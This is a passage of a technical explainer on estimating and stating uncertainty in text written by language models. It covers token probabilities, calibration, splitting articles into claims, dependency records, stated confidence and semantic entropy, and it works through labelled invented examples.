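# Uncertainty in text written by language models: estimating it, stating it and correcting errors

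## What confidence means for machine-written text

Uncertainty estimation for machine-written text means assigning each statement a probability that it is true and testing whether those probabilities are accurate. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce reports, proofs, reviews and reference articles faster than people can read them. A false sentence in such a text usually has the same grammar and assured tone as the true sentences around it, so readers cannot identify it by its style. Whoever runs the system needs another way to find false sentences and estimate how many remain.

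The probabilities a language model computes at each step of writing do not measure how likely its statements are to be true.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) likewise describes text generation as drawing one token at a time. Every date and name in a finished article is generated this way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the text so far includes the user's instructions and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The same model therefore computes different probabilities when the prompt contains a good source.

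Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model assigns probabilities of 70% to Canberra, 20% to Sydney and 10% to Melbourne. (The figures are invented, and each name counts as one token.) The software could always take the most probable token, which is called greedy selection. If it instead draws at random according to these probabilities, it picks Sydney in one run out of five on average.

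A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw, without changing what the model has learned. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 Canberra's probability rises to 91%, at T = 2 it falls to 52%, and as T approaches zero the draw becomes greedy selection.

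Lin therefore separates the distribution that a model has learned from the particular sample that a reader sees. An article is one sample, and a second run might have named a different city. Nothing on the page marks the sentences where that could have happened. Near zero temperature, by contrast, the model returns almost the same answer on every run, whether right or wrong, partly because of the setting. Operators cannot always choose that setting. Anthropic's guide to moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 told developers to set either temperature or a related sampling parameter, but according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, such settings no longer have any effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

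### The probability of a sentence

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give this product as the classical confidence score for generated text. It is a poor guide to truth because, as Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space*, it depends on the length of the answer and the particular words in it. For example, a true sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 90%, would score only about 12%.

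*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of 817 questions that some people answer falsely. One of them, "What happens if you smash a mirror?", shows the problem. The following probabilities for whole answers are invented.

| Answer | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| You will have seven years of bad luck. | 20% | no |
| Nothing, apart from the broken glass. | 12% | yes |
| You get broken glass and nothing else. | 10% | yes |
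| The glass breaks, and that is all. | 9% | yes |
| It just breaks. | 8% | yes |
| All other wordings of the true answer | 31% | yes |
| All other wordings of the superstition | 10% | no |

Suppose a language model gives the true answer to a question 70% of the probability. Its most probable single sentence can still be a false one that repeats a superstition, because the superstition has a nearly fixed wording, while the true answer's 70% is split among dozens of wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even though they express the same answer.

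For short answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together partly solves the problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, that share tracked accuracy closely when the model answered directly. It often failed to track accuracy in models further trained by reinforcement learning, and it also failed on mathematics problems when models reasoned step by step before answering. Lin notes that most production models have had some further training, so an operator cannot assume that the base-model result applies to them. The method is also harder to apply to long claims, because nobody can list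 all the ways of phrasing them.

Even a perfect sum over wordings can give a falsehood a high probability. If the training text repeated the superstition in the table more often than the truth, the superstition's wordings could total 70%. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. In their tests, the smallest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave a true but uninformative answer to the mirror question, while the largest version predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

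Those results are dated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training reduces some errors of this type, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Famous superstitions are easy to target with such training, but few people are looking for an error about a minor battle or a chemical property, which also becomes likely text when websites copy it from one another.

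### Why a model's answers vary

Probabilities also spread out for reasons unrelated to whether the model's text is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates uncertainty about which claim comes next, about its wording, and about the fact itself. In a biography, the next sentence might concern a painter's birth or her schooling, and it might use "was born in" or "came from". Only the choice of place, such as Leeds or York, affects whether the sentence is true. Uncertainty about the content itself also comes in several kinds, which call for different responses.

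**Ignorance of a fact.** Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no general pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned from its training text. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many texts repeat it. A document that gives the date would remedy this kind of ignorance.

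When a question has several acceptable answers, a model can give each one a low probability even though all of them are correct. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses the example "Name any prime number below 208". There are 46 such primes, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each about 2%. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model has the knowledge it needs and still produces varied, valid responses.

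Vague questions behave in a similar way, but a model's answers don't always show that the question was vague. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a given model produces, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of them. A weaker model may therefore interpret the question the same way every time, so its answers don't vary and the reader doesn't learn that the question had another reading.

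Some uncertainty arises because an outcome is not yet settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that no extra training data or context would let a model predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy. A sentence that names the winner of next month's election is less uncertain than a coin toss because polls improve the forecast, but some doubt remains until the vote.

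Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric, and work on language models usually counts ambiguity in a question as aleatoric too. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this two-way split too crude for language models, and Liu and colleagues also find it insufficient. Grouping ambiguity with chance hides a practical difference, since a clarifying question resolves an ambiguity but doesn't help predict a coin toss. Braun and colleagues divide uncertainty into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general category for the rest. Conflicting evidence is separate from missing information because an operator who finds two sources with different casualty figures for the same battle has information but may still be unable to say which figure is right.

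A low probability on a token does not show whether the model is unsure of a fact or is choosing among many correct answers. It may well be a warning when the model states someone's birthday, but not when the model is asked for any prime number, since many answers would be correct.

### Claim, confidence, calibration, discrimination

Estimating confidence in a text starts with its claims rather than its sentences, because a sentence can contain more than one claim. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" makes one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes.

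Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a system assigns to a claim being true. It concerns the world, not the wording. Lin and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks a vaccine is likely to work, whose confidence is about the vaccine and not the string of letters "vaccine". Liu and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim from uncertainty about the question as a whole. When a model is asked to name a prime below 208, its choice may be unpredictable, but the claim "7 is a prime below 208" deserves a confidence close to 1.

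A single claim about the past is either true or false, so testing a confidence of 0.8 takes many claims. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims are true. About 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are then true, and the same match holds at other levels, such as 60% or 95%. Kalai and colleagues cite the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

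Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, regardless of its absolute level. A system that gave every true claim a confidence of 0.31 and every false one 0.30 would discriminate perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

The opposite failure, perfect calibration with no ability to separate true claims from false ones, is easier to miss. If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 claims and 800 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated. But an editor with time to check only 200 claims can't use those scores to choose the most doubtful ones, because all the scores are the same. If she picks 200 at random, she can expect to catch about 40 of the 200 false claims, the same number as without the system.

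Assigning the same confidence to every answer has, in some tests, given better calibration than training a model to state its own confidence. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write out its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. They compared it with a constant, the single confidence value that scored best on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.0 percentage points for the trained model and 8.5 for the constant. The constant did well there only because GPT-3's accuracy happened to be close to its accuracy in training. On questions with several correct answers, the gap was 16.4 points for the model and 31.1 for the constant. GPT-3 got a median of 65% of those questions right, compared with 21% of the training problems, and a constant cannot adjust to such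 a change.

Discrimination depends on which claims the system has to tell apart. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, report that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones among several attempts at the same question. A score that only reflects how hard the topic is would have this weakness. It could rank articles on obscure chemistry below articles on famous battles, but it wouldn't help find the one wrong sentence in an article.

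### A worked batch

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A system has written 500 articles with 20 claims each, and 400 of the 10,000 claims are false. These figures were chosen for easy calculation and are not evidence about any real system.

At an error rate of 4%, a batch of 500 articles with 20 claims each contains 400 false claims. If the false claims were spread at random, each article would have a 44% chance of containing none (0.96²⁰), and about 280 articles would contain at least one. A system that assigned 96% confidence to every claim in the batch would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help anyone find the false claims.

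Of the 400 false claims, 240 are answers that vary from one run to the next, as guessed birthdays do. The other 160 are stable errors, wrong answers that the model gives nearly every time, so asking the same question again will not expose them.

An operator who takes on such a batch first splits the articles into claims and records what each claim is based on. The operator then estimates how likely each claim is to be true, tests those estimates, and looks for errors that repetition and agreement hide. These results let the operator choose checks and put a bound on the remaining error rate. Finally, the operator states the remaining uncertainty for readers and corrects any errors found after publication.

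## Splitting a text into claims and recording what each depends on

A single verdict on a whole article is too coarse to act on. In the worked batch, about 280 of the 500 articles (56%) contain at least one false claim if errors are independent. Rejecting those articles would remove all 400 false claims, but also about 5,200 true ones.

A single confidence score for an article has the same defect. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims with a separate confidence for each before it writes the final answer. In their illustration, the model gives one unverified date in a biography a confidence of 0.3 without affecting the other claims.

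### FActScore and SAFE

Sentences are also too coarse to check as single units. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Their method splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then calculates the percentage that a chosen source supports.

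Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into individual statements, human annotators revised the splits, and other annotators checked each statement against Wikipedia. The average share of statements that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searches the web. These scores are out of date, but later work still builds on the method.

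FActScore measures whether one source supports each statement, which is not quite the same as whether the statement is true. It gives every statement equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong shoe size. It also ignores omissions, so a biography containing only two facts that are easy to get right can score 100%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it also splits an answer into individual facts but checks them with a search engine instead of a fixed source. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) adds that SAFE replaces pronouns with the names they refer to and sets a target number of facts, K. An answer with far fewer than K supported facts scores lower, which removes the advantage of saying very little.

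### From paragraph to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a procedure called Claimify, in which a language model carries out most of the steps. The steps, with a final comparison added, are as follows.

1. Split the text into sentences, and supply the neighbouring sentences and headings as context.
2. Separate statements that evidence could settle from opinion and advice. Claimify discards the opinions, but an operator can keep and label them.
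3. Resolve ambiguous wording. In "They will update the policy next year", the context has to identify "they", the policy and the year. If readers would still disagree about the meaning, set the sentence aside for an editor.
4. Write each claim as a full sentence that makes sense outside its paragraph. Put any added context in brackets, because inferred words are less reliable than words in the text.
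5. Compare each claim with its original sentence, and delete any claim that the sentence does not support. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, recommend this filter because the splitting model can introduce claims of its own.

The extractor must copy the text's mistakes. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) tell the model to leave incorrect information unaltered and to accept that claims may contradict one another. If the extractor corrected a wrong year, the claim would pass its check and the error would stay in the text.

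If the goal is the smallest possible claim, the splitting never ends. Metropolitansky and Larson, for example, start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" and arrive at "California exists". It is practical to stop when splitting a claim further would only give pieces that need the same evidence.

Here is an invented paragraph from an article that a system wrote in 2026:

> The Aldmere Bridge opened in May 1931. It was therefore 88 years old when the county council closed it to lorries in September 2019. Its steel probably falls short of the national standard, which dates from 1936. If the council approves repairs next year, lorries will return by 2029. It is the most beautiful bridge in the county.

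| No. | Claim | Type | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Aldmere Bridge opened in May 1931. | sourced fact | county record |
| 2 | The county council closed the Aldmere Bridge to lorries in September 2019. | sourced fact | newspaper report |
| 3 | The national standard [for bridge steel] dates from 1936. | sourced fact | text of the standard |
| 4 | The Aldmere Bridge was 88 years old when the county council closed it to lorries. | calculation | claims 1 and 2 |
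| 5 | The steel in the Aldmere Bridge falls short of the 1936 national standard. | inference | claims 1 and 3 |
| 6 | If the county council approves repairs in 2027, lorries will return to the Aldmere Bridge by 2029. | forecast | council plan |
| 7 | The Aldmere Bridge is the most beautiful bridge in the county. | judgement | taste |

Claim 5 no longer contains "probably", which the system stores beside the claim so that an editor can compare it with the confidence. The inference also depends on an unstated premise that builders before 1936 seldom used steel of that quality. The extractor should list this premise as a claim too, or it will never be checked.

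What a checker examines depends on the type of claim. For a sourced fact, the checker reads the source passage. For a calculation, they check the inputs and arithmetic, and for an inference, the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. Forecasts can't be checked yet, and judgements are left out of the count of true and false claims. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) also sorts claims by what they rest on, but it uses measurements, inferences, analogies and citations, with no separate type for forecasts or judgements.

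### What splitting can lose

A true sentence can produce a false claim if the extractor drops a qualifier. If claim 2 is shortened to "The county council closed the Aldmere Bridge in September 2019", a check may show that cars still used the bridge in 2020 and flag an error that isn't in the article.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of France's population being 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. Their system keeps the population figure as the core claim and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A checker can then mark the year wrong without rejecting the rest. On 157 biographies, the resulting scores were closer to human scores than those of two other methods, but by less than one percentage point with every model tested.

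Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often lost context changes the verdict on a claim. They had a model rewrite each claim with all its missing context, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Some of those differences may have arisen because the searches returned different pages.

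Splitting a conditional does more damage. An extractor might turn claim 6 into "The county council will approve repairs in 2027" and "Lorries will return to the Aldmere Bridge by 2029". The article makes neither forecast, and if the council refuses the money, a later check could mark both as false. Step 5 should catch this, because the original sentence supports neither half. Keeping only the second half is no better, because the condition is lost. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that losing caveats or conditions can make the remaining facts misleading even when many are kept.

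Some misleading texts contain only true claims. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In one original summary, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up and she goes out with John. The retelling puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

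They then measured how often a method scores a faithful summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got 64.2% by reading each text whole. A newer model would probably do better at that, but a better model would not help a method that checks each event separately. Every event in the reordered summary did happen, so the order has to be checked too.

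Chiang (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a similar fault in paragraphs that combine facts about different people with the same name. Each fact is true of one of them, but the paragraph is misleading because it presents them as a single person. Four open models scored more than 10% lower on a metric designed to detect this than on FActScore.

No known rule for splitting prevents all of this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. It is safest to check the pieces and then the whole claim. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested this with small models that split each claim rigidly into who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, splitting reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Where splitting reduced accuracy, comparing the evidence again, this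 time with the full claim, recovered about half of the loss.

### How much depends on the splitter

An error rate per claim depends on how many claims the splitter finds. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies of 500 people, and the FActScore changed with the splitter. Depending on the splitter, the original sentences supported an average of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction.

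Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on the same collection of chatbot answers, and the extractors produced between 7,420 and 27,717 claims. DnD produced the most claims and was the least faithful. The text implied only 89.1% of its claims, so about 3,000 were additions. VeriScore produced the fewest claims, and the text implied 99.2% of them, but they covered only 56% of the checkable content. For Claimify, the text implied 99.0% of the claims, and they covered 88% of the checkable content.

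Repeated claims also distort the error rate. If an article has 20 claims and one is false, its error rate is 5%. If the splitter writes the false claim in three slightly different forms, the same article's error rate becomes 3 out of 22, or 14%. Annotators for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) judged FActScore's splits complete but highly repetitive.

Recent splitters make few outright mistakes. A manual review of 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misstated the text and 13 that needed outside context. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, reports faults in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. But two faithful splitters can divide the same text into different numbers of claims, so an operator should use one version of a splitter for a whole batch and name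 it next to any error rate.

Splitting a text into claims does not by itself make checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that the benefit depends on the evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the passages relevant to each claim and judged whether the claim was true.

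When the language model Qwen3-14B received those passages and judgements, its score for assessing whole rumours rose from 0.56 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the passages alone, it was 0.55. On another dataset, where the model had no judgements and saw the same undivided evidence after every claim, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. An operator who splits a text therefore has to record which passage belongs to which claim and what earlier checks found.

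### The dependency record

A dependency record holds this information for each claim. The entries below, also invented, cover one sourced fact and one inference.

| Field | Claim 1 (opening date) | Claim 5 (quality of the steel) |
|---|---|---|
| Type | sourced fact | inference |
| Source passage | "opened to traffic, May 1931", county record, page 12 | none |
| Earlier claims used | none | claims 1 and 3, and the unstated premise about early steel |
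| Generating model and date | Model A, 3 March 2026 | Model A, 3 March 2026 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Checks passed | passage matches claim, 4 March 2026 | none yet |

Kadaboina proposes a similar record for AI agents. For a citation, the record stores the exact excerpt, the time of retrieval and a hash, a short code computed from the source file that reveals any later change to that file. Kadaboina says the record cannot stop someone from fabricating a source. A matching passage shows only that the article reports its source accurately. The proposal comes from a single researcher, who tested the software and its logic but not its use by auditors.

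In Kadaboina's scheme, a check can mark a claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable, and the third option is worth having. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with a weaker checker that left 35% of claims undecided. With matched evidence, the weaker checker's results led to nearly the same score on whole rumours (0.58, against 0.60 for Qwen3-14B), though its runs varied widely.

The system should record what each claim depends on while it generates the claim. If it searches for a source afterwards, it may find one that agrees with the claim but wasn't used to produce it.

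With the links in place, an operator can see what one premise supports. Claim 8 below comes from later in the same invented article.

```
                         ┌──> Claim 4: it was 88 years old at the closure
Claim 1: the bridge  ────┼──> Claim 5: its steel falls short of the 1936 standard
opened in May 1931       └──> Claim 8: it is older than the Eastgate Bridge (1934)
```

Suppose the bridge really opened in May 1937. Claim 4 is then false, because the bridge was 82 at the closure, and claim 8 is false too. Claim 5 has lost its support but may still be true, because a builder could have used poor steel after 1936. These links between claims can also be used to filter out conclusions along with their premises, and editors can use them to trace a published error to the papers that depend on it.

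These links also make false claims cluster. If the 400 false claims in the batch were grouped four to an article, only 100 articles would contain an error, rather than 280. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often. They suggest that earlier errors carry forward and that biographies open with commonly repeated facts such as nationality.

### The arithmetic of a chain

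One false claim in an article usually doesn't affect most of the others, but a proof or a long calculation may depend on every step. Suppose an argument has 50 necessary steps and each is 99% reliable. If errors are independent, the probability that all 50 steps are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. It rises to 95.1% if each step is 99.9% reliable and falls to 7.7% if each is 95% reliable.

This is the probability that the argument has no faulty step. The conclusion can still be true when a step is wrong, just as claim 5 can be true when its premise is false.

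If failures are correlated, the probability that all 50 steps hold can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, even if each step is still right 99% of the time. It is 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same run, because the 50 risks of 1% add up. It is 99% if the steps only fail together, for instance because the model misreads the problem in one run out of 100 and otherwise makes no mistakes.

Most real cases probably fall between these limits. Suppose that in 0.5% of runs a misreading makes every step wrong, and that the remaining failures are independent. All 50 steps then hold with probability 0.995 × (0.99/0.995)⁵⁰ = 77%. If 99% instead means the chance that a step holds when all the earlier ones do, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%, without assuming independence.

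If the dependency record shows that the conclusion uses only 30 of the 50 steps, the probability that it holds also rises, to 0.99³⁰ = 74%. Deriving each step in a second way raises it far more, provided that either derivation is enough and the two fail independently. Each step then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the whole chain holds with probability 0.9999⁵⁰ = 99.5%.

If both derivations always fail together, for example because they use the same mistaken source, the second adds nothing and the figure returns to 60.5%. A dependency record can reveal a shared source, but not a mistake that the model learned in training and repeats in both derivations.

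## Estimating how likely a claim is to be true

An operator can get the confidence in a dependency record in four ways. They can use the probabilities that the model computed while writing, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or read its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

None of these scores is a trustworthy probability until the operator has compared it with claims whose truth is known. Even before that comparison, a score can be good or bad at discrimination, meaning separating true claims from false ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every true claim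 scores above every false one.

### Token probabilities

The software keeps the probability of each token it picks and combines these into one score. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. Suppose each word is one token and a model wrote "The bridge opened in May 1931" with these invented probabilities.

| Token | The | bridge | opened | in | May | 1931 |
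|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 95% | 60% | 98% | 70% | 40% |

The product of the six words' probabilities is only 14%. Taking its sixth root corrects for the length of the sentence and gives 72%, but this average is high despite the doubtful year because the other five words are easier to predict. The minimum, 40%, falls on the year itself, but the minimum can also mislead. If the year had a probability of 80%, the minimum would be the 60% on "opened", where the model was only choosing a verb.

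Such scores carry information about errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used several of them to decide whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, should solve a maths problem itself or pass it to a stronger model. The decisions were graded by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the problems the model can solve and those it can't. Decisions based on the minimum token probability of one answer scored 0.76. Untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57.

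*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how widely Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, spread its probability over the possible first tokens of each answer. On 1,000 trivia questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.701.

The probabilities that models assign to their answers are far too high, though, to be taken at face value. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. The probability of the predicted answer differed from the models' accuracy by 68 to 75 percentage points on average. Reasoning before the answer can add to the problem, because the final tokens then mostly copy the result of the written working, and their probability may be close to 1 even if the working is wrong.

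The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many operators lack. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, but the companies behind closed models decide whether to return them. In a long text, the splitter has rewritten the claims, so the software must also find the words in the original article that each claim depends on, such as a name or a date, and score only those.

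### Stated confidence

Any operator can ask a model for the probability that its answer is true. The model can give this number in the same response as the answer, or the operator can send the finished answer back in a new call and ask for it then. Researchers call the number from this second call P(True). With an open model, they can also read P(True) from the probability the model gives to the token "True".

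Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested both on two commercial models, using 99 trivia questions for each. They also sampled three more answers to every question and counted how many matched the original. The AUROC values were as follows.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
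| P(True) from a separate call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The method that takes the least compute did very well here. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences in the table mean little. Averaging stated confidence with agreement gave no statistically reliable improvement. DeepSeek's P(True) was too low, averaging 0.776 although 91% of its answers were right.

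The answer key had to be corrected before these figures could be interpreted, because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found seven correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight.

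A model's stated confidence depends on how the operator asks for it. The same researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once in different words and once as the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In a batch of 10,000 claims, 400 to 900 would pass or fail because of the prompt, which is at least as many as the false claims in the batch. An operator should therefore use one fixed prompt and store it with the scores.

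Small models do much worse. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of Cacioli's trivia questions but answered only 57% of them correctly. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554.

The confidence a model states also depends on how it is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which the evidence either settled a question or left it open. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one, so the model should say that the pencil might be in the blue box. When the evidence left the question open, Qwen3-4B was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of these cases. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode,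 which may have made it more overconfident.

An operator can ask a model to put a numerical confidence beside each claim in a long text. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.9. Five false claims are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the gap can be narrow. An operator who checked only claims with confidence below 0.8 could miss many errors.

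### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

An operator can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. This requires only ordinary access to the model, but the temperature must be above zero. Meyer and colleagues set it to 0.8 for DeepSeek Flash but had to use the default for Claude Sonnet 5, which accepted no temperature setting. Agreement scores from two models may therefore differ because of their settings.

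The score is also coarse because it uses three extra answers. It can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many claims tie, which probably explains part of its low AUROC in the table above.

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a test for made-up answers in 2024. The steps are as follows.

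1. Put the same question to the model several times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other: whenever the first is true the second must be true, and the reverse. A language model judges both directions.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers. The result is the group's share, p.
4. Compute H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

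Suppose an operator asks a language model ten times what year the Aldmere Bridge opened. Seven answers give 1931 in various wordings, two give 1937 and one gives 1929.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| It opened in 1937. | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| It opened in 1929. | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total (H) | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy, H, is 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, H would be ln 10, or 2.30. If they all had the same meaning, there would be one group with p = 1, and H would be −1 × ln 1 = 0.

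Semantic entropy is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning, even if they are wrong. It could therefore help to find the 240 errors in the worked batch that vary between answers, but not the 160 that stay the same. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Entropy is calculated for the whole question, so the claims "it opened in 1931" and "it opened in 1929" both get 0.80. To score one claim, the operator can use the share of answers in that claim's group, which is 0.7 for 1931 and 0.1 for 1929. The two measures can also rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the example (0.69 compared with 0.80), but its leading answer also has a smaller share (50% compared with 70%).

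Grouping answers by mutual entailment separates answers that differ only in how detailed they are. "It opened in May 1931" entails "it opened in 1931", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two answers go into different groups and raise the entropy even though they don't contradict each other. Asking only for the year avoids this.

On a recent model, semantic entropy showed no clear gain over simpler methods. In the maths test by Yang and colleagues, it scored 0.75 with five answers per problem, while simple agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and the minimum token probability scored 0.76 with a single answer. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which probably helps less in maths, where the final answer is a number or a formula, than with questions whose answers can be worded in dozens of ways. Operators of open models still have a reason to try token probabilities before generating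 repeated answers.

The computation adds up quickly. Sampling ten answers for each of 10,000 claims takes 100,000 generations. To group the answers, the software can test each new one for entailment, in both directions, against one member of each existing group. That takes 18 judgements for a claim whose ten answers all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

A long text needs an extra step first, because nobody can group whole articles by meaning. The operator turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year did the Aldmere Bridge open?", and asks the model without showing it the article. The answers can test only what the question leaves open. "When did the county council close the bridge to lorries?" tests the date but assumes the closure, so ten answers could agree on September 2019 even if the council never closed the bridge.

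SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks a text without writing questions. The model writes the whole text again several times from the same prompt, and a checker judges whether each new version supports each sentence of the original. A sentence that few versions support gets a poor score. But a new version may leave a fact out without contradicting it. If six of ten new articles on the bridge say that it opened in 1931 and the other four don't mention the date, only 60% of them support the claim, although none contradicts it. This would lower the scores of minor details most, because each new version is likely to omit them.

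### Answers that change from day to day

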